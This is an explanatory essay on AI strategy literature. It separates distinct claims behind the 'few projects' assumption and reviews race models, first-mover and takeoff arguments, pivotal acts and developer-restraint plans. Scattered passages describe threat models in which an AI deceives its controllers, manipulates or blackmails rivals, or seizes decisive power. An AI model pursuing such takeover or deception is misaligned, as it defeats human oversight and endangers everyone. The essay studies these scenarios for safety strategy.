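# Distinct versions of the few-projects assumption in AI strategy writing

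## Four claims behind "only a few projects"

The few-projects assumption is that only a small number of projects would matter in building advanced artificial intelligence. It appears in much of the writing on AI strategy, which is about how companies, governments and researchers might get through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe. Authors use the assumption in quite different ways. Someone who hoped that one careful team would finish first needed its rivals to be behind, while someone who hoped that the leading companies would agree to slow down needed those companies to be few and willing to sign. For such an agreement, it mattered much less which company was ahead.

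The phrase "only a few projects" covers four claims: that few actors would be at the frontier of capability, that few could train dangerous systems, that few could deploy them, and that someone could coordinate or control those few actors. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

### Basic terms

An *actor* is whatever unit a claim counts, such as a company, a state, a research group or a person. The choice of unit can change the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a technological lead large enough to allow world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book run by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage when it alone held atomic bombs. KatjaGrace found this plausible for the country, but added that any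 small group involved would have had a hard time dominating the world the same way. So one actor may have had the advantage if the claim counts states, but probably none did if it counts small groups.

Developers *train* a modern AI model by running a very large computation over data, which gradually adjusts numbers inside the model called *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. *Deployment* means running the model on actual tasks, for oneself or for customers. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send queries and receive answers. Others publish the weights as an *open-weight model*, which anyone may download.

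*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates it to investment. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations at current hardware prices, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). The combined function, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), is *compute efficiency*, or how much performance a dollar of training compute yields. It rises as chips and algorithms improve. Performance here means a measured quantity, such as a language model's error rate in predicting text. Capabilities are things the model can do in the world, and they may appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

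The *frontier* is the best capability that exists at a given date. *Lead time* is the time between the first actor reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. It varies by capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the research group Epoch AI's general index, but by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to the group's *Open-weight models*.

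The *danger threshold* is the level of capability above which a system could cause a catastrophe. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave examples of models that might be above it, including one that lets a non-expert design and make new biological weapons and one that evades human control by deception. They conceded that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. It does not move when the frontier moves, though it may move for other reasons. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, urged work to reduce the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. If that work succeeds, the threshold rises, because a system that could have caused a catastrophe in an unprepared world no longer can.

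### The claims as counts

Each of the four claims is about how many actors have some property on some date. "Few" has no agreed value, and a claim that is true when there are ten companies may be useless for a plan that works only if there is one.

The *frontier claim* is that few actors have a system at or near the best capability that exists on a given date. It depends on how many actors are within some margin of the leader, not on whether the leader's system could hurt anyone. For example, a handful of teams led computer chess in the 1990s, though their programs endangered no one. Because the claim is relative, it can stay true indefinitely, however capable other actors become, as long as the leaders keep improving.

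Under the *training claim*, few actors could train a system above the danger threshold. The yardstick now stays put. "Could" is about ability and leaves out intention, so a company with the money, the chips and the engineers counts even if it has no plan to try. (The engineers matter: as Pilz and colleagues note, compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model.)

An example from Pilz and colleagues shows how one of these first two claims can be true while the other is false. A large investor, a smaller company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training while compute efficiency rises. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor becomes able to first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor's newest model is well past X, so the investor is still alone at the frontier even though all three can train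 a system with X. If X is dangerous, the frontier claim still holds in this three-actor example, but the training claim no longer does.

The *deployment claim* is that few actors can run a system above the danger threshold, whoever trained it. Running one requires the weights and the means to use them. Bostrom made a similar point about free software in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017): it benefits only people who have the hardware and skill to use it. Those requirements are far easier to meet than the ones for training. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to use, which meant that many more actors could afford to misuse one than to create one. Most users would still have needed to rent advanced hardware in the cloud, since these models seldom ran on consumer machines.

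The deployment claim doesn't count API customers, because they use a capability without possessing it and the developer can monitor them, refuse their requests and cut them off. But they should be counted to the extent that the developer's safeguards fail, and Anderljung and colleagues had already reported that hostile users had found ways around such safeguards.

The fourth claim, the *coordination claim*, is that the actors that matter are few enough, and in the right position, to agree on restraint or be made to accept it. Assessing this requires knowing which actors the agreement must include as well as how many there are, and that depends on where the danger lies. If a system might escape control during development, the agreement must include every actor able to train above the threshold. If the danger is misuse, it must also include every actor able to run such a system, which may be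 a far longer list.

It also matters whether outsiders can undermine the agreement. If three leading companies promise to stop just short of the danger threshold, their promise protects people only until a fourth company, which made no such promise, crosses that threshold. The agreement is useful for roughly as long as the fourth company takes to catch up, unless the three can stop it or get it to join.

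### Cases that separate the claims

Suppose three companies are two years ahead of everyone else, and only they can train systems above the danger threshold. One of them publishes the weights of last year's model, which is behind the frontier but above the threshold. The frontier and training claims are still true, but the deployment claim becomes false once enough people have downloaded the weights. The three companies can still agree to hold back their next models, but they cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

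If the same three companies distrust each other but no weights ever leave them, the first three claims hold but the coordination claim may not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model from which we can work out how much distrust matters when the number of actors is fixed. In it, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The teams' capabilities vary over a range *µ*. When *µ* is small, cutting corners on safety has more effect on who wins.

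If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, the probability of disaster when every team plays its best response is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*. With three teams and *µ* set to 1, the risk is two in three at full enmity, one in three at an enmity of one half, and zero at an enmity of one third. In this version of the model, the risk for a given *µ* depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two teams at full enmity (a risk of one half) are worse than five at an enmity of 0.2 (no risk). The model is very simple, and nobody has a way to measure *e* for real companies, but it is enough to show that having few teams does not by itself ensure restraint.

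By contrast, in a third case, forty companies have the money and skill to train a dangerous system, and a dozen of them are close to the frontier, but all forty buy their chips from a single supplier. The frontier and training claims are false. The coordination claim may still be true, because a government with authority over the supplier could ration the chips or attach conditions to their sale without needing all forty companies to agree. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is wary of treating AI in the same way, stresses the enormous effort that nuclear nonproliferation took, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. But it grants that the policy was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Control through the chip supplier would be weaker in one respect,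 because it would cover only future sales, and chips already in a company's data centre would keep working.

### When the claims coincide

Two conditions make these differences disappear.

Under the first, the danger threshold lies exactly at the frontier, so the actors at the frontier are the ones who can train a dangerous system, and the frontier and training claims are the same. This fairly describes the moment when the first actor crosses the threshold. Before then, nobody can train a dangerous system, however many actors are at the frontier. Afterwards, the frontier moves past the threshold, and the number of actors able to cross the threshold can grow even if the number at the frontier stays the same.

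*Frontier AI Regulation* shows how easily the two can be confused. It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. To find such models, it proposed looking at those that advance the state of the art, perhaps by picking out training runs above a very large amount of compute, with 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold. This was reasonable in 2023, when, in the paper's assessment, no deployed model yet had such capabilities but the next generation might. The paper also acknowledged that the proxy would become less reliable, because once dangerous systems had been identified, some training runs would be likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art. But by then "frontier" had come to mean both that a model was among the most capable and that it was dangerous, and a reader could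 easily take evidence of one as evidence of the other.

The second condition is that weights never leave the developer that trained them. In that case, only an actor that can train a dangerous system can have one, so the training and deployment claims coincide. Pilz and colleagues explicitly assumed this in their basic model, in which actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Later in the paper they dropped this assumption and discussed how others get access through APIs, published weights and theft.

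Early scenarios tended to assume both conditions without stating them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI is so powerful that the race ends when one team builds it, and only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. No second team builds an equally dangerous system a year later, and nobody copies the winner's. A single number, *n*, can therefore stand for the teams in contention, the teams able to build the AI, the teams that would run it if they won, and the parties to any agreement. The paper's advice to encourage teams to merge makes sense on all of these readings, so there was no need to distinguish them.

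Writers kept using a single number of projects after the setting it came from no longer applied. Bernardi and colleagues warn that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows. That is surely right, but "developers of advanced AI" could mean those at the frontier or all those past some fixed level, and the second group can grow while the first does not. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* asks what would change if several Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) became one. Such a merger would settle how many Western projects are at the frontier, but not how many actors could train a comparable system some years later or run a leaked copy.

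Some later work does distinguish the dates. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first demonstration at the frontier and its wide availability, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. The buffer ends when many actors can use the capability, whether or not they could have trained the model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner sets out and rejects an argument for nonproliferation that also depends on who can use a capability. The worry is that advanced coding and research abilities would help terrorists and other bad actors carry out massively harmful attacks, and a terrorist group needs only to get hold of such a system.

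### Wei Dai's table of success stories

In 2019, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the online forum LessWrong, made an early, partial separation of the claims. Dai had noticed that safety researchers often had different outcomes in mind when they spoke of building "safe" AI, and collected five "AI safety success stories" to show the differences.

In the *Sovereign Singleton* story, an autonomous superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. A *Pivotal Tool* is a more limited system. People use it for a *pivotal act*, a single use of powerful AI that ends the danger from other AI projects, and it then stops and waits for instructions. A *Corrigible Contender* follows its users' short-term preferences and competes on their behalf with comparable systems that serve other people or nobody. An *Interim Quality-of-Life Improver* is a relatively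 safe, limited system that benefits people while world powers restrict AI development and researchers work on safety. A *Research Assistant* helps a project that is already ahead extend its lead.

Wei Dai compared the stories on seven points. Four concerned matters such as how autonomous the AI would be and how hard the safety problems were. The other three bear on the number of projects:

| Story | Capability advantage required over competing agents | Controlled access | Assumes strong global coordination |
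|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | None | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Yes | No |

These correspond roughly to the frontier, deployment and coordination claims, and the stories differ in which of them they require. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver requires controlled access but no capability advantage. The Corrigible Contender requires none of the three, so it is the only story here that could still work in a world of many projects.

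Two of these terms match the claims only loosely. A "high" capability advantage is stronger than the frontier claim because it requires one safe system to be well ahead, so three evenly matched leaders would not satisfy it. "Controlled access" refers to whether only a small number of people are given access to the safe AI, whereas the deployment claim is about dangerous systems, including other people's. A developer could guard its own model perfectly while a rival's dangerous model is free to download.

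The table has no entry for how many actors can train a dangerous system, and two of the stories are hard to judge without one. A pivotal act that has to stop two hundred rival projects is a different undertaking from one that has to stop two, but the table would list both as "high" advantage and "no" coordination. The gap also showed in the discussion under the post, where Wei Dai, who had credited the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver to the safety researcher Rohin Shah, asked whether Shah's version also relied on strong global coordination. Shah replied that this was "more of a free variable". He said the world might not need very strong coordination, but that coordination would be essential if powerful unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) turned out to be really easy to build.

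## Plans in which the first project decides the outcome

Two of the stories in Wei Dai's table, the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool, require one safe system to be well ahead of its competitors, but don't require the competitors to agree to anything. They belong to an older line of thought, in which the first project to build a sufficiently powerful AI determines what happens to everyone. If that is true, the main job of a safety plan is to make sure the first project gets it right.

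Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early and careful version of the argument. He drafted it in 2006 as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or a small group can make it fail catastrophically. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

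He thought that unanimous strategies were unworkable and that majoritarian ones sometimes worked, given decades of effort and some luck. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

That is a reason to prefer a local strategy, but not a reason to think one would work for AI. Whether it would depends on what the machines can do, to each other and to us. Yudkowsky described four scenarios, each resting on two assumptions. (A "Friendly" AI, in his vocabulary, is one whose goals are good for humanity.)

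| Scenario | How much harm an AI can do | How much protection an AI can give |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from a few unFriendly ones |
| Easy local | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | One Friendly AI, with human institutions, can fend off any number of unFriendly ones |
| Difficult local | The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly | The first AI past the same threshold, if Friendly, can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or can secure humanity's future some other way |
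| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another, or otherwise solve the problem |

The majoritarian scenario tolerates many projects. Most researchers would not want to build an unFriendly AI, they would copy each other's successes, and the law could penalise those whose systems caused damage. Society would survive the bad systems that got through. In the unanimous scenario, even a small number of projects is fatal in the long run. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. Building AIs that choose to stay below some level of capability would not help unless those AIs could stop other people from building AIs without that limit.

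According to Yudkowsky, people cannot choose between these scenarios, because whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe depends on which AI designs are possible.

### The first-mover effect

The difficult local scenario describes what Yudkowsky called a *first-mover effect*, in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence. He took this seriously because an AI's ability might jump suddenly. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks huge to people but is tiny on the scale of possible minds. Human ancestors became much more effective under roughly steady selection pressure. An AI might also absorb a lot of extra hardware once it was competent enough to take it.

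His remaining reason was about self-improvement. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *r* further improvements. If *r* is 0.9994, one initial improvement produces about 1,700 in all, including itself, and then the process dies out. If *r* is 1.0006, the expected number grows without limit. So a very small difference between two projects' systems could make one a useful research tool and the other the start of an *intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good used that term in 1965 for machines that make themselves smarter and so find still more ways to do it, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

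Yudkowsky gave three examples of a first-mover effect, which differ in how far ahead the winner has to be. In the first, an AI goes from the start of runaway self-improvement to superintelligence within weeks, and projects are sparse enough that no rival starts the same process in time. In the second, two AIs are nearly level. One solves protein folding three days before the other and gets working nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the other's research. In the third, the first AI to absorb the Internet keeps other AIs from doing so, and halts or slows the other projects by economic domination, blackmail or manipulation.

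Only the first of these examples depends on there being few projects. In the nanotechnology example, there could be a dozen teams within a month of each other, and the first to finish would still win. A first-mover effect therefore doesn't strictly require the frontier claim, but a plan built on the effect requires something closer to it, because the winning project must have taken the time to make its AI Friendly. With a dozen teams that close together, the leading team would lose its lead if it stopped for two months of safety work.

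The historical example Yudkowsky offered was our own species. Chimpanzees are a hairbreadth away from us in evolutionary terms, and *Homo sapiens* still ended up with all the technology because it got there a little earlier. The comparison does show that a small difference in minds can produce an enormous difference in power. It is weaker evidence about rival laboratories, which can read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. (The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky, expected progress to be spread across many developers.)

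Yudkowsky chose to plan for the difficult local scenario partly because he thought sharp jumps were likely, but more because of what would happen if he were wrong. He argued that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through a gradual rise, while a design that assumes a gradual rise may fail completely if there is a jump. If no jump came, people could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly and would have lost nothing by over-preparing.

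That seems right about engineering but less clearly right about strategy, because a project that hurries to be first may push its rivals to hurry too. This is the danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and a later switch to the majoritarian strategy would not undo it.

*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI* discusses Yudkowsky's account of the first-mover effect and warns that, if the effect is strong, whoever controls the first AI may use it selfishly at everyone else's expense. Few people would destroy the world on purpose, but plenty might use unlimited power for themselves while sincerely believing that everyone was benefiting. The post predicts that any first mover will come from a project with a rich backer, such as IBM, Google or the US Department of Defense. These concerns don't count against the first-mover effect itself, but they mean that having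 one careful leader is a good outcome only if the leader is careful about whose interests the AI serves as well as about engineering.

### Lead time against the speed of takeoff

In his examples, Yudkowsky specifies leads of days or hours without considering how large leads usually are. Bostrom addressed that question in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). To assess whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, he compared the lead between rivals with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

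Bostrom argued that leads would not disappear even with heavy spying and no secrecy. Some projects have better staff or happen on better ideas, and a rival that backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. Leads can also be hidden from outsiders. Academic cryptographers published two major techniques in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

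If takeoff lasts days, two projects are very unlikely to go through it together. If it lasts decades, several probably will, and in between it could go either way. Bostrom cared less about how many projects were in takeoff at once than about whether they came out of it close enough together that none could dominate the rest, which depends on the shape of the takeoff as well as its length. He compared two projects to cyclists climbing a hill, one some way behind the other. The gap between them widens when the leader gets over the top and starts downhill.

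Bostrom used *crossover* for the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The two projects are in takeoff together for half a year. But the leader reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover at month 15 and begins its fast growth.

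The same six-month lead has quite different results if takeoff is much shorter or longer. If takeoff lasts four weeks, the leader finishes 22 weeks before the follower starts. If it lasts six years, with the crossover still three-quarters of the way through, the leader finishes at month 72. The follower passed the crossover at month 60, so it has had a year of fast growth and is only six months from the end. In general, if a takeoff lasts *T* and a fraction *f* of it comes after the crossover, a leader with lead *L* finishes before its rival reaches the crossover only if *L* is greater than *fT*. With *f* at one quarter and a lead of six months, this happens in any takeoff shorter than two years. In a longer takeoff, six months could still be decisive if growth at the end is steep enough, but the leader then faces a rival that is also improving very quickly.

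All this assumes that the follower can't simply copy the leader. It also explains little about how a lead would build up before the crossover. KatjaGrace pointed out in the reading group on Bostrom's book that most of a project's improvement at that stage comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who took part in the same discussion, agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its kind of research suddenly became what mattered. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought governments were more likely to seize a very rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

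Bostrom's argument applies even if AI is easy to build. He thought it might take a very large research program but that a small group might also manage it, and he did not rule out a lone hacker with the last critical idea. In the hacker's case, a great many people might be able to do the same a year later, and the training claim would be badly false. The hacker could still win, provided the takeoff was fast.

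A project that gains the advantage may also not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, in the Baruch plan of 1946, and Stalin refused. Bostrom listed several reasons why people might not use such an advantage, including risk aversion, moral limits and the fear that fellow conspirators would turn on each other next. He doubted that these would restrain an AI to the same degree. The nuclear case is discouraging for anyone hoping that a *human-controlled* project will use its lead to make the world safe, because the United States did not manage to do so in its four years of monopoly.

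### Kokotajlo's reply to the slow-takeoff objection

By 2019 many people who worked on AI risk had come to expect something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with growth spread over many projects, rather than a takeoff of days or weeks. They argued that no project could pull ahead in that world, because it would have to out-innovate all the others combined and coalitions would form against any frontrunner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture of growth but argued that there was still a 30% or greater chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

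He thought that a few times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. So a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would have been decisive, if any country had gained one. If everything goes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and 3 years, and leads of that size look quite ordinary for a technology project.

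He used a toy model to show how a project could get one without out-innovating the rest of the world. Each project produces innovations at some rate and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has access to the most innovations, even if the other projects together produce far more. Its lead over the next project keeps growing.

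Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader hoards 12 a year and the runner-up hoards 5. After five years the leader is 35 innovations ahead. The runner-up gains 105 a year, counting both published innovations and its own, so it needs four months to reach the leader's current position. In a world moving 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, four months is equivalent to about 33 years at the Industrial Revolution's pace, which is enough by Kokotajlo's standard. In a world moving only 10 times faster, it is equivalent to about three. To build the three-year lead needed in that slower world, the leader would have to hoard 68 innovations a year, about two-thirds as many as the whole world publishes. So much of the original objection still applies at the slow end of his range. As Kokotajlo noted, a project whose hoard helped it innovate faster would do better, and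 the gap could then grow very quickly.

The model also works only if projects can keep their hoarded technology secret and stay solvent without selling it. Kokotajlo argued that faster research would not make leaks and spying 10 to 100 times more common, because people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, so investors were evidently willing to wait for profits. But in a very fast-growing economy, a company that sells its technology can reinvest the profits and soon outspend one that doesn't. A company might avoid this problem by selling access to its systems while keeping their design secret, and a government could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project.

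Kokotajlo replied to the worry about coalitions that research depends on rare individuals talking face to face, which is harder to share across an alliance than trade is. Besides, a coalition that did succeed would itself be one project with a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the project is a company, a state or a coalition. His historical evidence is about states, which have armies and can tax, while most of his argument about AI is about companies. A company 30 years ahead of everyone else would still be subject to the police of the country it was in.

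Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument for the claim in the post's title, though not the claim itself. In a note added to the post, he wrote that it made "a big mistake", and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he recommended against including it in a review of the year's best posts. He had come to think that the more widely a takeoff is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. The evidence on spying has also moved against the 2019 post. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reported that security experts at major AI companies thought China had probably penetrated those companies already.

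In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, still argued that a few decades of military progress would be decisive. His example, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*, was the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The war is good evidence about a lead over one country, but much weaker evidence about a lead over the rest of the world, which would include several countries with nuclear weapons.

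### Pivotal acts and the time limit in *AGI Ruin*

A project with a temporary lead has to use it before it runs out, by carrying out a pivotal act. This act can be much less than ruling the world. For example, Kokotajlo imagined a project that could take over but instead helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, gives the fullest account of why such an act would be necessary. People cannot just decide not to build AGI, he wrote, because GPUs (the chips used to train AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he argued, five other actors will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power. If the powerful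 actors all hold back, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the two years and the five actors, so they are best read as a guess at how quickly others would follow the leader. If the five arrived at even intervals, the first would arrive about five months after the leader. This fits the rest of the essay, which often describes a rival (usually Facebook's AI laboratory) destroying the world six months later, though in places the delay is one, two or three years.

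A leader in this position gains little by building a safe but weak system, since the rival can still build a dangerous one. While the number of actors with AGI is "few or one", they must use it for something large enough to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky's standard example was burning all the GPUs in the world, which he did not advocate but offered as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He also held that no AI weak enough to be safe for that reason could carry out such an act. The rivals are roughly as capable as the leader's own staff, so reliably stopping them requires a system that can do things people can't. Such a system is dangerous if its makers get its goals wrong, and they have to get them right on the first serious try.

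Suppose that once the leader can build a dangerous system, it needs *A* months to make the system safe enough to use and to carry out the act. The first rival gains the same ability *L* months after the leader. The plan works only if *A* is less than *L*. Almost all of Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022 was about *A*, which he thought was far too long for any existing project. Theft of the leader's weights could shorten *L* to almost nothing.

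These plans require one leader with enough lead time, which is a stronger requirement than a small group at the frontier, and that leader must keep its weights secure until it has acted. The number of actors able to train such AI has to stay small only over the same period. Rivals don't have to agree to anything, but they must be unable to prevent the act. Nor does AI have to stay hard to build, because the act is supposed to deal with that. Burning the GPUs, for example, would make trainers scarce when they otherwise would not be.

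*AGI Ruin* denies that the ability to train a dangerous system will remain with a few actors, but the only hope it considers depends on a short period when only one actor, or a handful, has that ability. The leader must act quickly because many others will soon be able to train such a system too. By the same reasoning, if the first rival were always only days behind, a pivotal act would be hopeless unless the leader could make its system safe and use it within those days.

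Some writers who accept that more and more actors will gain this ability favour restraint over a race to act first. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for prohibition because better algorithms might one day let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Measures to prevent superintelligence would then have to be more onerous and would fail sooner. Kokotajlo has also moved towards restraint. His roadmap "AI 2040", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes great openness about AI research between the United States and China to delay superintelligence.

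## Plans in which a few developers agree, or are made, to hold back

In the plans described so far, the leading project uses its lead to settle the outcome alone. In a second group of plans, the leading developers hold back, and either they or governments keep everyone else from going ahead without them. Some of these plans depend on developers restraining themselves, while others depend on a few states controlling the supply of computing power, which would leave developers little choice.

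### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The simplest version is a promise by one company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

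Such a promise helps more when fewer projects are racing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity and *µ* set to 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. If one of two teams joins the other, the race ends. If one of three joins another, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. If one of ten does so, the risk falls only from 90% to 89%, because the team it joins still has eight rivals. So the clause depends on the frontier claim, counted in projects, holding for roughly the last two years before AGI. It requires very little coordination, since only one party makes a promise.

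The clause also covers only the less worrying case, in which the leading project is a careful one. If a careless project were in front, OpenAI would presumably go on competing, since the same charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. Two companies with identical clauses, each convinced that it was the more careful one, could race each other all the way to AGI without either violating its clause.

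OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The company's newer principles leave the clause out and, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, don't mention stepping aside for anyone. Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Unlike the 2018 clause, this plan has no trigger and names no beneficiary. It works only if several companies and states are willing to wait at the same time, so it depends much more on the coordination claim.

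### Karnofsky's "Magma"

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked out a much fuller plan in a series of essays in 2022. He used a method he called *nearcasting*, answering strategic questions as if transformative AI would arrive in a world much like the present one. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, systems that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology.

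His main character is an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It also has between six months and two years to take extra safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Magma may cause a catastrophe itself if it deploys a system whose goals turn out to be wrong (*action risk*), but if it holds off, someone less careful may cause one (*inaction risk*).

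Karnofsky gave two possible reasons why Magma could have time for the delay. It might be well ahead in money, algorithms or staff, or its closest competitors might be about as cautious as it is. In the second case, five companies could be level at the frontier and Magma would still have its six months if all five wanted to use them for safety work. If a sixth company did not, Magma would lose that time. The plan then doesn't strictly need few actors at the frontier, though it is easier to believe that five companies are all cautious than that fifty are.

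Magma starts by working on the safety of its own systems and guarding their weights. It also looks for deals with other companies, from sharing information to holding equity in each other to a full merger. Karnofsky thought these deals would become easier once it was clear that Magma was likely to lead, because in 2022 companies seemed to have very different ideas about which of them would matter.

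Once Magma has a powerful and reasonably safe system, it uses it for protection. The system might find and patch security holes, look for signs of dangerous AI, or compete with unsafe products so that their makers earn less. Magma also keeps improving its systems so that the safe ones stay ahead. Karnofsky also imagined an International AI Agency, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body, to monitor projects and pressure dangerous ones or shut them down.

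This plan is less abrupt than a pivotal act, because no single use of AI has to end the danger and Magma leaves the world's governments mostly as they are. But it requires more than a short lead. Karnofsky wrote that the six months to two years was only the initial gap and that the whole scenario might take longer, with Magma trying to stay ahead through several rounds of better systems.

Two commentators on the scenario added that the most careful company may not end up with the safest system. Suppose one firm has a 10% chance of producing a system with thoroughly good goals and a less careful firm has a 4% chance. The first firm then tests its system, and more often than not the results push its estimate below 4%. If so, it should prefer to let the other firm go ahead. The commentators suggested that leading companies agree to deploy whichever system looks safest, regardless of who built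 it. This resembles OpenAI's clause, except that the agreement is mutual and the companies use tests to choose which of them benefits.

### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield, in which everyone wants to be in front but a single mine could endanger all the racers. He divided the racers into cautious and incautious actors. He hoped that, at any given time, the cautious actors would together have the power to *contain* the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by keeping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

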